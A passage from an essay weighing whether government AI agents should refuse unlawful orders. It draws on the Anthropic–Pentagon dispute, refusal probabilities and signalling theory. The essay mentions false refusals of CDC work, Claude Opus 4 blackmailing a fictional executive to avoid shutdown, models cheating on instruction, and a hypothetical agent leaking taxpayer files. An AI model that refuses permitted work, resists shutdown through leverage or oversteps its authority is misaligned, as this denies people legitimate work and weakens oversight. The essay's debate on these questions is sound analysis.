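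On 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act is worded more broadly than section 3252. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it.

The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The act therefore "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (opinion quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On this reading, Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. Its inability to access a model after delivery didn't matter either, because it had already shaped the model's behaviour in training.

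The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. If a model refused to cooperate during an operation, people might die.

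Lin had treated the dispute over the operation as minor. By her account, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking with another contractor, and Amodei had then assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object. But the worry about reliability is fair. Lawfare argued in an early analysis that the exclusion went beyond what the law allows, yet still conceded that Claude posed some real reliability problems for the government.

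The majority rejected the free speech claim because it saw a contract dispute, in which Hegseth acted when Anthropic refused an essential term. It also found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had not followed the 2018 act's procedure for advance notice, but the judges thought that doing so would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Henderson would have ruled the other way because she thought the act also required hostile intent.

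The two courts' readings of the procurement laws are compatible, since the laws are worded differently, and the majority didn't dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had acted without malice. But the courts disagree about free speech, even though they considered the same events. Hegseth's announcement supports Lin, because much of it attacks Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. However, he had tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused that term, which supports the majority.

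The Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September, five days after the appeal ruling, for ending all its use of Anthropic's products. Lin's injunction still stood, so civilian agencies could keep using Claude, and military contractors could use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. As of mid-October, according to Steptoe, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely.

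Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that under the panel's reading the act "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

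The government also still had some interest in Anthropic's models. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using the company's new Mythos model in April.

### When the model itself refuses

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to sign a contract, which is different from a model refusing an order. The two are easy to confuse because the company's terms and the model's training often rule out the same uses. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon contract were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon followed them. If military staff had used Claude for mass surveillance anyway, only Claude's training could have stopped them, and neither lawsuit established whether it would have.

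In a smaller episode in 2025, Claude itself refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of the model. The prompts most likely concerned dangerous germs and triggered safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adjust the CDC's access. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

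On the available evidence, these were false refusals, and Anthropic was right to remove them. But the same procedure would also remove a correct refusal. The IRS could tell its supplier that a general-purpose model was wrongly refusing specialist enforcement work, and a supplier that can't see the prompts would have to rely on the agency's account. The change would also attract little attention. No one resigned or published a letter over the CDC's adjustment, and it became an issue in court only because the government's lawyers cited it to show that Claude was unreliable.

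The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument, and its reasoning could apply to law-following AI as well. According to Mondaq's summary, ordinary training and safety guardrails can count as "manipulation" under the 2018 act if they risk disrupting a government function. A developer who trains an agent to refuse unlawful orders is deliberately making it withhold a function in some cases. Executive agencies generally can use the act, so others besides the Pentagon could try to exclude such an agent.

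The developer could reply, with good reason, that an agent that refuses only unlawful orders withholds nothing the government has a right to. A court might find it unreasonable to exclude a supplier solely for such refusals. But every model wrongly refuses some requests, so the agency could cite those refusals instead. It would also insist that the orders the model refused were lawful, and judges who defer on national security might accept this.

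An agency can also avoid having to replace or alter a model that refuses by never installing one. Before approving a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate the work it will do. Such testing is sensible for any important software, but testers could also use it to reject a version that refuses too much, and no one outside the process would see this as replacing a refuser. An executive who wanted to screen human recruits this way would have to ask them whether they would break the law, and could not count on honest answers.

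Anthropic's punishment may also affect how other suppliers train their models. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and she thought the punishment was probably intended as a warning to other AI companies. A developer might respond by training its government models to refuse less, so the executive would not need to replace them.

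The publicity also led employees of OpenAI and Google, as well as 149 former judges, to file briefs supporting Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, however, argues that a supplier that can withhold technology is a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

### Ten officials and ten copies

Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has a 70% chance of complying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If ten copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model has a 70% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 70%, because the copies all give the same answer.

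On average, seven out of ten comply, whether they are independent officials or copies of one model. But the officials will disagree about 97% of the time, whereas the copies never do. The copies' uniformity can also work against the executive, because there is a 30% chance that they all refuse and the operation stops. Ten independent officials would all refuse only about once in 170,000 orders.

An executive who can switch models doesn't have to accept a 30% risk of refusal. If six models are available and each has an independent 70% chance of complying, the chance that at least one will comply is 1 − 0.3⁶, or 99.9%.

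An executive can replace people too, as Nixon did in 1973. An executive who needs ten willing officials would have to ask about 14 on average, and about four would refuse. Finding one willing model would take about 1.4 tries, with an average of 0.4 refusals. The executive would therefore face about ten times as many refusals from people, and each official who refuses also becomes a witness and leaves a post to fill.

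These figures depend on how many officials the order needs. If it needs any seven out of ten, enough independent officials comply 65% of the time, close to the 70% for copies. If it needs only one signature, six officials are as easy to bypass as six models. The case for keeping people is therefore strongest where an order takes many people to carry out, such as a mass arrest, and weak where one person can do it.

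Real officials don't decide independently either. They read the same legal opinions, fear the same bosses and watch what their colleagues do, as the prosecutors did in the Adams case. Suppose half of all unlawful orders come with a persuasive legal opinion, and each official complies with 90% of those but only 50% of the rest. The average compliance rate is still 70%, but the chance that all ten officials comply rises from 2.8% to 17%.

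In general, if the probability of complying, *P*, varies from one order to the next, the chance that all *n* officials comply is the average of *P*ⁿ. This is never lower than the *n*th power of the average *P*, so shared influences of this kind always help an executive who needs everyone to comply. But they make it harder to find one willing person or model, as the table shows.

| How similar the answers are | Chance that all ten comply | Chance that at least one of six complies |
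|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| Partly alike (90% on half the orders, 50% on the rest) | 17% | 99.2% |
| Identical | 70% | 70% |

Officials are usually near the middle of this table. An executive who hires for loyalty moves them towards the bottom row and eventually raises the 70% as well.

Copies of one model don't always behave identically, because they may receive different prompts and their answers are partly random. This variation obstructs an executive less than disagreement among officials does, because an appointee can restart a copy that refuses and ask it again.

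Models from different companies aren't independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods. In the dice experiment by Köbis and colleagues, three of the four models were equally likely to cheat when told to. If models were just as alike in refusing, it would be much harder to find one that complies. Suppose an agency gives six models an order so blatantly criminal that each has only a 5% chance of complying. The agency would find at least one that complies about 26% of the time. If it also had an open model that it had retrained to comply 99% of the time, its chance would rise above 99%.

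## Does refusal restrain anyone if the refuser loses nothing?

Elliot Richardson's resignation in 1973 saved Archibald Cox's job for a few hours at most. It hurt Nixon because millions of people heard about it and concluded that something was badly wrong. Few of them would have sent telegrams to Washington if the refusal had come from an AI agent asked to draft Cox's dismissal letter.

A sceptic would explain this by what Richardson gave up. He left one of the highest offices in the country, and people assumed he wouldn't do that over something minor. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, makes this point about at least six prosecutors who resigned that January. They objected to pressure to investigate Renee Good's widow instead of the immigration agent who killed Good. The post adds that a public resignation creates common knowledge, meaning that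 everyone hears about it and knows that everyone else has too. An AI agent's refusal might not do this, since it may appear on only one screen.

Officials also have reputations. Danielle Sassoon had been a law clerk to Justice Antonin Scalia, a hero of American conservatives, so it was hard to dismiss her letter about the Adams case as the work of a Democrat. Officials who resign can also act as private citizens. The Contrarian's *The Golden Age of Resignations* lists some of their options, including educating the public, alerting lawmakers and making a record for the courts. James Comey testified to the Senate about the hospital visit. Richardson ran for the Senate in 1984 but lost his party's primary.

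The AI agent at the IRS that refuses to audit eight political opponents loses nothing by refusing. Congress can't put it under oath, and it may start its next task a second later. The appointee can say the software is faulty. People would easily believe that, because software often is faulty and the D.C. Circuit has already accepted Claude's refusals as evidence of unreliability.

### Why people believe a resignation

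Economists call an act like Richardson's a costly signal, meaning one that others believe because someone insincere would not accept the loss it brings. The standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Spence asked how employers can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them.

In Michael Spence's example, a good worker is worth 2 to an employer and a poor worker is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but each unit costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he gets no education. A good worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so she gets the 1.5 units, and employers end up paying each worker what they are worth. If education cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice, and employers couldn't use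 education to tell them apart.

Even a large sacrifice makes a signal believable only if making it is less worthwhile for insincere people than for sincere ones.

Suppose a tax official has to choose between resigning over the eight audits and silently opening them. Resigning would mean losing a career worth 10, in arbitrary units, and gaining public respect worth 6. An official who thinks the audits are illegal would lose 7 by staying, in guilt and fear of prosecution. Spence counts psychological costs too. An official who merely dislikes the president would lose nothing by staying.

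Either official would lose 4 by resigning. The honest official would lose 7 by staying and so resigns, while the other would lose nothing by staying and so stays. Anyone who sees a resignation can therefore infer that the objection is sincere.

A resignation is a useful signal only if the career given up is worth between 6 and 13. Below 6, perhaps because television networks are hiring former officials, the president's opponent resigns too, and a resignation proves little. Above 13, even the honest official stays. Within the range, a more valuable career means a greater loss for the people who resign but doesn't make them more believable. Spence noticed the same thing about education. When employers demand more of it than they need to, good workers are worse off and employers learn nothing extra.

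Outsiders often can't tell how much an official gave up by resigning. CREW lists two acting IRS commissioners, Doug O'Donnell and Melanie Krause, among those who resigned in protest in early 2025. They had refused to give Elon Musk's cost-cutting team data on undocumented residents that the team wanted to share with immigration officials. O'Donnell's nearly four decades at the IRS gave his objection weight, but he was also probably close to retirement, so he may have lost less than a younger colleague would have. The Treasury still signed a data-sharing agreement with the immigration agency that April.

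Cost is also evidence only of sincerity, and a sincere official can still be wrong about the law.

### Refusals that work without a sacrifice

The simplest reply to the sceptic is that withholding labour can stop an act whether or not anyone admires the refusal. If the agent won't open the eight audits and nobody else does, the eight taxpayers never get a letter. A strike likewise stops a factory even if all the strikers have better jobs waiting. But this reply is weaker the easier the agent is to replace, and an appointee can often find another model.

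The other reply is that people can believe a signal because they know how often it is wrong. Spence allows for this when he writes that signalling costs take the place of "a reputation for signaling reliability", which job applicants don't build up because they look for work too rarely. Officials also resign too rarely to build one. An AI model, however, may receive thousands of orders a day in tests and in offices, so somebody can count its mistakes. Similarly, people leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off if it has rarely given false alarms, even though sounding it involves no sacrifice.

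How far to believe an agent then depends on its error rates. The following numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for officials or for government agents. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful. An agent refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Officials resign over 10% of unlawful orders and 0.01% of lawful ones. For 100,000 orders, this gives:

| Who refuses | Refusals of the 100 unlawful orders | Refusals of the 99,900 lawful orders | Share of refusals that are right |
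|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that refuses 1% of lawful orders | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Officials who resign | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Agent that refuses 0.09% of lawful orders | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The first agent refuses nine times as many unlawful orders as the officials do, but most of its refusals are mistaken, so an appointee who called one a malfunction would usually be right. The sceptic therefore has a good point about agents with error rates like these.

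In general, if a share *q* of orders is unlawful, and someone refuses a share *a* of unlawful orders and a share *b* of lawful ones, the chance that a refusal is right is

*q* × *a* / (*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*).

For a given *q*, this depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. The officials are 1,000 times as likely to resign over an unlawful order as over a lawful one, while the first agent is only 90 times as likely to refuse. To match the officials' ratio, the agent would have to cut its false refusals from 1% to about 0.09%. Refusing more of the unlawful orders would hardly help, because even if it refused all 100, only about 9% of its refusals would be right.

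Refusals also become more believable when the executive breaks the law more often. If 1 order in 100 is unlawful, about 48% of the first agent's refusals are correct, as are 91% of the resignations.

Compliance is also evidence that an order was lawful, and the agent's compliance is stronger evidence than the officials'. If officials carry out an order and nobody resigns, the chance that it was unlawful falls only from 0.1% to 0.09%, because officials rarely resign even over unlawful orders. If the first agent carries out the order, the chance falls to about 0.01%. An honest executive could fairly cite the agent's compliance as reassurance, but a dishonest one could cite it just as easily whenever the agent failed to recognize an unlawful order.

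A reputation for accuracy is harder to build in government than in Spence's job market. Employers there eventually learn how productive each worker is and correct their beliefs. Outsiders may never learn whether a refused order was unlawful, because courts seldom rule on orders that were never carried out. The agent's record would therefore have to come mostly from tests, in which the examiners decide which answers are right. An executive could also deliberately damage that record by having staff send the agent hundreds of lawful orders worded to look suspicious and then publish the number it refused.

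What a refuser loses and how often it errs both matter less if outsiders can read the order. They had to take Sassoon's word for what happened at the January meeting, but anyone could read Emil Bove's memorandum ordering her to drop the case. An agent's log could contain the eight names exactly as the appointee typed them. That would be better evidence than an official's memory of a phone call, provided someone outside the appointee's control could see it.

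### Refusing without fear

The loss that makes a resignation believable also keeps most officials from resigning. In the example above, an executive who raised that loss above 13, perhaps by threatening to investigate anyone who left, would stop the honest official from resigning at all. People outside government face similar pressure. Current and former Google employees told the BBC that speaking publicly about the company's military work could put their careers at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Google says its policies prohibit retaliation.

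An AI agent has no mortgage, pension or family to threaten. If its training has made it firmly inclined to refuse political audits, an appointee can't frighten it into opening them. It might therefore refuse in the cases where officials are too afraid to.

But having nothing to lose doesn't make an agent refuse. In the cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents lost money if they refused and the models lost nothing, yet the people refused more often. A model might also respond to threats. Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. A model that acts to avoid being replaced might obey an unlawful order for the same reason.

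Agents may have a clearer advantage over officials who stay in their posts. Marginal Revolution warns that people who would refuse one great betrayal can be worn down by small compromises, such as attending a meeting or signing a form, until the intolerable feels normal. Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so the model that opens a case on Friday is the same one the IRS installed on Monday. The appointee might still get it to give way over a long conversation, but would have to start again in the next one. The gradual compromise could instead happen at the developer, if its staff agreed to remove one inconvenient refusal after another.

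The post raises the same worry as Albert Hirschman, that the best people leave first. It concludes that American officials currently do more good by staying and resisting through lawful channels, for example by demanding written orders or prompting an inspector general's review. An AI agent that refuses an order stays in place, at least until somebody replaces it.

### Who pays instead

When an agent refuses, its developer may lose something. Anthropic lost its government contracts for keeping two limits on Claude's use, which is much better evidence that it meant to keep those limits than any published promise.

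A promise can mean little until keeping it requires a sacrifice. In 2018 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis and the Google scientist Jeff Dean pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google signed a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent months trying to prevent the deal, complained that the people who made the pledge had stayed at the company. He pointed out that Hassabis says the company's principles haven't changed, even though Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons from Google's AI principles.

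Behaviour documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, are promises of this kind until a customer objects to a refusal. Even Anthropic's sacrifice is limited evidence. A company can win staff and customers by standing up to a government, so its net loss may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic was also defending limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so we can infer little from its stand about how Claude would respond to the eight names.

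Developers' employees may also have something to lose. On 9 March 2026, hours after Anthropic sued the government, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting the company. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signers, including Dean. Protect Democracy filed the brief for them, and its *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes them as writing that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting".

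Irpan (2026), one of the signers, wrote in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that signing might affect his career, though he didn't expect much effect. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract but had gone far too far by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. By Spence's logic, a signature proves little if the signer risks little. But the signers were also helping a competitor, and OpenAI had just taken the kind of deal that Anthropic refused. People usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's own side. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the employees filed their brief in Washington too. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, so it is hard to say whether the brief influenced anyone.

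Others gave up more. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), she thought that before making the deal, OpenAI should have deliberated more about spying on Americans without a judge's oversight and about weapons that can kill without a person's approval. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse both uses.

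In April, about 600 Google employees petitioned against classified military work, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Turner resigned in June, and his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes Google's contract restrictions as even weaker than OpenAI's. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, and the engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. The deal went ahead, and Google says its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

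Liguori's first, smaller protest was to stop work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She had been working on electricity grids, so the Pentagon lost nothing. She later decided that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. In a strike, many people would have withheld their labour.

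Google's employees had more success in 2018, when their objections helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. Staff can sometimes change what their own company does, but the government can still go to a competitor.

These employees differ from officials in what they know. Sassoon could describe a meeting she had attended and an order she had received. Kirsch could say only that Google appears to have little ability to see how the military uses its models. Turner had been closer to the negotiations, but he left most private conversations out of his essay and told readers that they couldn't verify his characterisations of the rest and should "weight them accordingly". If the Pentagon gave an unlawful order to a model on its own classified network, the developer's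 employees probably wouldn't know they had a reason to resign.

Outsiders learn very little when someone leaves without stating a reason, however much that person gives up. Dean had left Google by August 2026. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal.

If a government asked the developer to train a refusal out of a model, an employee would have to do the work. That employee would be in a position more like Sassoon's and could refuse, resign and explain why. None of the 2026 protests followed such a request. The employees who resigned were objecting to contracts, and Liguori also rejected the whole race to build general-purpose AI. Their sacrifices show they were sincere, but not that any particular order was unlawful.

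### Whether someone has to answer for a refusal

Sassoon signed her name to her refusal and risked losing her job or being disciplined if she was wrong. No one signs an AI agent's refusal or takes those risks for it. Some scholars think nothing could make the agent itself accountable in the same way.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a bureaucracy can hold its members responsible only if they respond reliably to penalties. People do because they can't help minding a lost promotion or a year in prison. A developer can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but someone can just as easily switch that response off or delete the memory of the penalty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore don't regard deleting a misbehaving system as punishment, and compare it to swatting a fly.

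By their argument, giving the agent something to lose would not answer the sceptic either. A developer could cut an agent's computing budget each time it refused an order, but the developer would also have decided how much the agent "minds" the cut. Outsiders would therefore learn nothing about the order from the agent's willingness to accept the cut.

Schmitz and Bryson warn about "ethics sinks", gaps in responsibility that people overlook because they mistake something for a responsible agent. Suppose an AI agent wrongly refuses to send troops during a real attack and people die. If the government blames the agent, the officials who chose it and the company that trained it escape blame. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that AI systems can never sensibly be legal or moral agents. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties of their own, but they would also hold developers and users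 responsible, so the two positions are closer in practice than they sound.

An agent may still restrain people even if, as Schmitz and Bryson show, nobody can hold it responsible. They suggest treating AI systems like a bureaucracy's other structures, such as its hierarchy and written procedures, which have no moral agency but still shape what people do. For example, a payment system that rejects any cheque without a second signature blocks the payment, even though nobody admires the system for its courage or takes the rejection as an accusation of theft.

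Officials are accountable because they respond to penalties, but this also lets an executive intimidate them. Pam Bondi relied on this when she threatened to discipline lawyers who declined to sign briefs. An AI agent that no one can punish escapes both the intimidation and the accountability.

If agents replaced most officials, public services would still lose the variety of moral outlooks among their staff. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that this variety is part of what keeps public services stable. It leads some people to question instructions or blow the whistle when others don't. Schmitz and Bryson think that giving copies of a model different personalities would not restore it, because anyone who runs the system can change those personalities at will.

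So an accusation needs a responsible person behind it, even though a refusal that only stops an act does not. If a log reached Congress showing that a White House appointee had tried to audit eight opponents, somebody would have to swear that it was genuine, explain how often the agent is wrong and answer the appointee's lawyers. An inspector general or an engineer who maintains the agent could do that, but either would be putting a career at risk.

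## Should an AI agent be able to refuse an elected government?

The White House appointee could object to the IRS agent's refusal without defending the eight audits, by arguing that voters chose the president, the president chose the appointee, and nobody chose the agent or the company that trained it. Emil Bove made a similar argument against Danielle Sassoon, who was also unelected. But Sassoon held a post that Congress created, had sworn an oath to the Constitution, and answered to a Senate-confirmed attorney general. A model's tendency to refuse comes from a private company's staff and affects every office that uses the model, whereas Sassoon could refuse only in her own cases.

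### The case for obedience

Most of the public argument has been about Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon rather than about a model refusing an order, but the main objections apply to both.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, argued in February that it is undemocratic for a company to add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply. He thought existing law dealt adequately with surveillance. On autonomous weapons, he pointed to Pentagon regulations covering questions such as how to stop a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. He still wanted the models to have some limits, as long as they suited military work.

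The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, is more concerned about the military's dependence on a company. In its August statement, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that judges may review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wants those "most accountable to the American people" to set the terms of war.

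The institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that once a supplier is deeply involved in military operations, the government may treat even uncertainty about the supplier's cooperation as a security risk (O’Neill 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). In November the institute also urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Presumably it meant that the more dangerous these systems are, the less a private company should control them.

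The government also calls Anthropic's limits a veto. Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses of its product, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Three days later, he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" in an announcement reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

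Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at the May hearing that the software might contain limits the government didn't know about. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

Michael's drone swarm shows why the timing of a refusal matters. If an agent running the base's defences stops for thirty seconds to consider whether it may fire, soldiers could die. No such failure appears in the public record, but a commander can reasonably worry about one.

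Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that didn't suit it. That works less well after a purchase. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, reports that US Central Command was still using Claude to identify targets during strikes on Iran in March 2026, after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove quickly. This supports the institute's point about dependence, but it also undermines the claim that Anthropic held a veto, because its model went on processing targets while the company was in open conflict with its customer.

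Semafor's *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* reports that the Pentagon compares AI models to other technology and weapons it buys, whose makers don't decide how it uses them. The comparison works for a missile because a person, who might refuse, still decides whether to fire it, but it works less well for an agent that takes over that person's job.

### Limits that Congress did not write

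In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the government's response "a brazen abuse of power". But he argues that elected representatives, not a company, should decide what the military may do with an important technology. Voters can't remove the company's leaders, and a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could quietly drop the limits.

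Gantt also thinks private limits make public ones less likely. After Watergate, Senate investigators exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI, people were outraged, and Congress passed a surveillance law in 1978. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do with AI and had less reason to demand a law. Gantt notes that Anthropic has asked for limits to come from a "statutory process". It did so in June 2026, when the government forced it to disable its newest models.

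This is a strong argument against a company adding its own rules, as Amodei did when he objected to surveillance that existing law might allow. It is much weaker against an agent that refuses an unlawful order. Voters also elect Congress, so a president who orders staff to break a statute overrides a law their representatives passed. Michael describes democracy as a system in which Congress legislates and people comply, which counts against such an order. Hegseth demanded access to Claude only for "every LAWFUL purpose" (his capitals).

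The eight audits would violate the First Amendment, which an elected majority can't override with an ordinary law. The amendment protects the president's opponents so that they can criticise him and run against him. A president who uses the tax agency to frighten them damages the elections that give him his authority, so he can't reasonably cite that authority to justify the audits.

The developer still influences how the agent interprets the law, and voters didn't choose the developer. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring government AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. The duty to refuse would then come from elected legislators, although the developer would still train the agents. The law professor Kimberly Wehle, quoted in Semafor, said that "AI is not democratically elected" while defending some of Amodei's claims. She feared that AI would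 take over decisions from Congress, the president and judges. That could also happen with obedient agents if the people giving the orders stopped making the decisions themselves.

### Friction inside government

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends disobedience on broader grounds in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*. He starts with Albania, whose government has announced that an AI avatar will award all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to prevent corruption. He thinks better design could fix many of the faults in such systems, including bias, but even a perfectly designed system would remove officials who argue with their superiors, demand reasons and slow down decisions they oppose. Livermore believes liberal democracy needs this friction to protect against "hasty, ill-considered,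 or tyrannical exercises of power".

He uses "algocracy" for a government in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, and "algoarchy" for one that has lost the places where officials could resist. Keeping a few people in the process wouldn't prevent an algoarchy if they sat alone in cubicles clicking "approve". They would need colleagues to argue with and a realistic chance of changing the decision.

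Even procurement involves politics, in his view. An official who gives a contract to a relative is corrupt, but giving contracts to a newly arrived community may help bring it into political life. An algorithm might not be able to tell the two apart, and might shut out groups that could later challenge the governing coalition.

Livermore concludes that some government functions can be automated, while others must stay with people who can disobey. He doesn't propose agents that refuse, because he assumes an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". This is an overstatement, since current models sometimes refuse. But a law-following agent would address only part of his concern. Much of the friction he values concerns lawful decisions, such as how a caseworker treats someone claiming disability benefits, and an agent that checked only for illegality would have no reason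 to slow those down.

In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, explains how AI could give presidents more control over the bureaucracy than they have ever had. No president can follow what nearly three million employees are doing, whatever powers the Constitution grants. In 1952, Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower, a general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

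Rozenshtein thinks existing technology could change this. A president's staff could use AI to read officials' emails for signs of dissent. The Department of Government Efficiency has already used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. The staff could also train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts until it predicted his preferences, and then pass every memo in the government through it. The model's prediction would stand in for his opinion even on matters he had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit. His staff could keep the model accurate by occasionally showing him a few of its decisions.

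In rulings in 2010 and 2020, the Supreme Court supported presidential control of the executive branch partly on the ground that the whole nation elects the president. Rozenshtein points out that if this reasoning were right, a model that copied the president's preferences into millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He regards this as absurd and says the Court's argument is "not actually a good argument". One problem is that neither the voters nor the president has considered the wetlands permit.

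He concludes that lawyers may need to reconsider the theory of a president in complete control, and that government needs places where the executive "doesn't speak with one mind". He favours using AI in government and lists law-following AI among possible safeguards, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means.

Another of Rozenshtein's examples suggests a limit that better training wouldn't remove. In it, a president has an AI system find every person who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against all of them. Legislators often set harsh penalties assuming that officials will pursue only the serious cases, so enforcing the law against everyone would be harsher than they intended. Yet Rozenshtein thinks the president could argue that the Constitution permits or even requires full enforcement, so a law-following agent might well help with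 it.

The argument from friction therefore supports keeping people in government more than it supports replacing them with agents that refuse orders. Neither author says how much friction is too much, and a government that wins an election by promising change can fairly complain when its own staff slow that change.

### When the agent is wrong

The safety objection to refusal applies whether or not the government is elected. Developers can't yet verify that a model's judgement is sound, so they want people to be able to correct the model. If they train an agent to override its principals whenever it is confident that they are wrong, it will also override them when it is confident but mistaken. Bad training could cause both the mistake and the confidence. Claude Mythos 5, for example, convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation.

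The harm from an agent's mistakes depends on what it is allowed to do when it distrusts an order. Suppose the IRS agent wrongly objects to 200 lawful orders a year. If it only declines, staff have to do those 200 jobs themselves. If it instead sends each file to a newspaper, it exposes taxpayers' private affairs in all 200 cases.

### Declining without resisting

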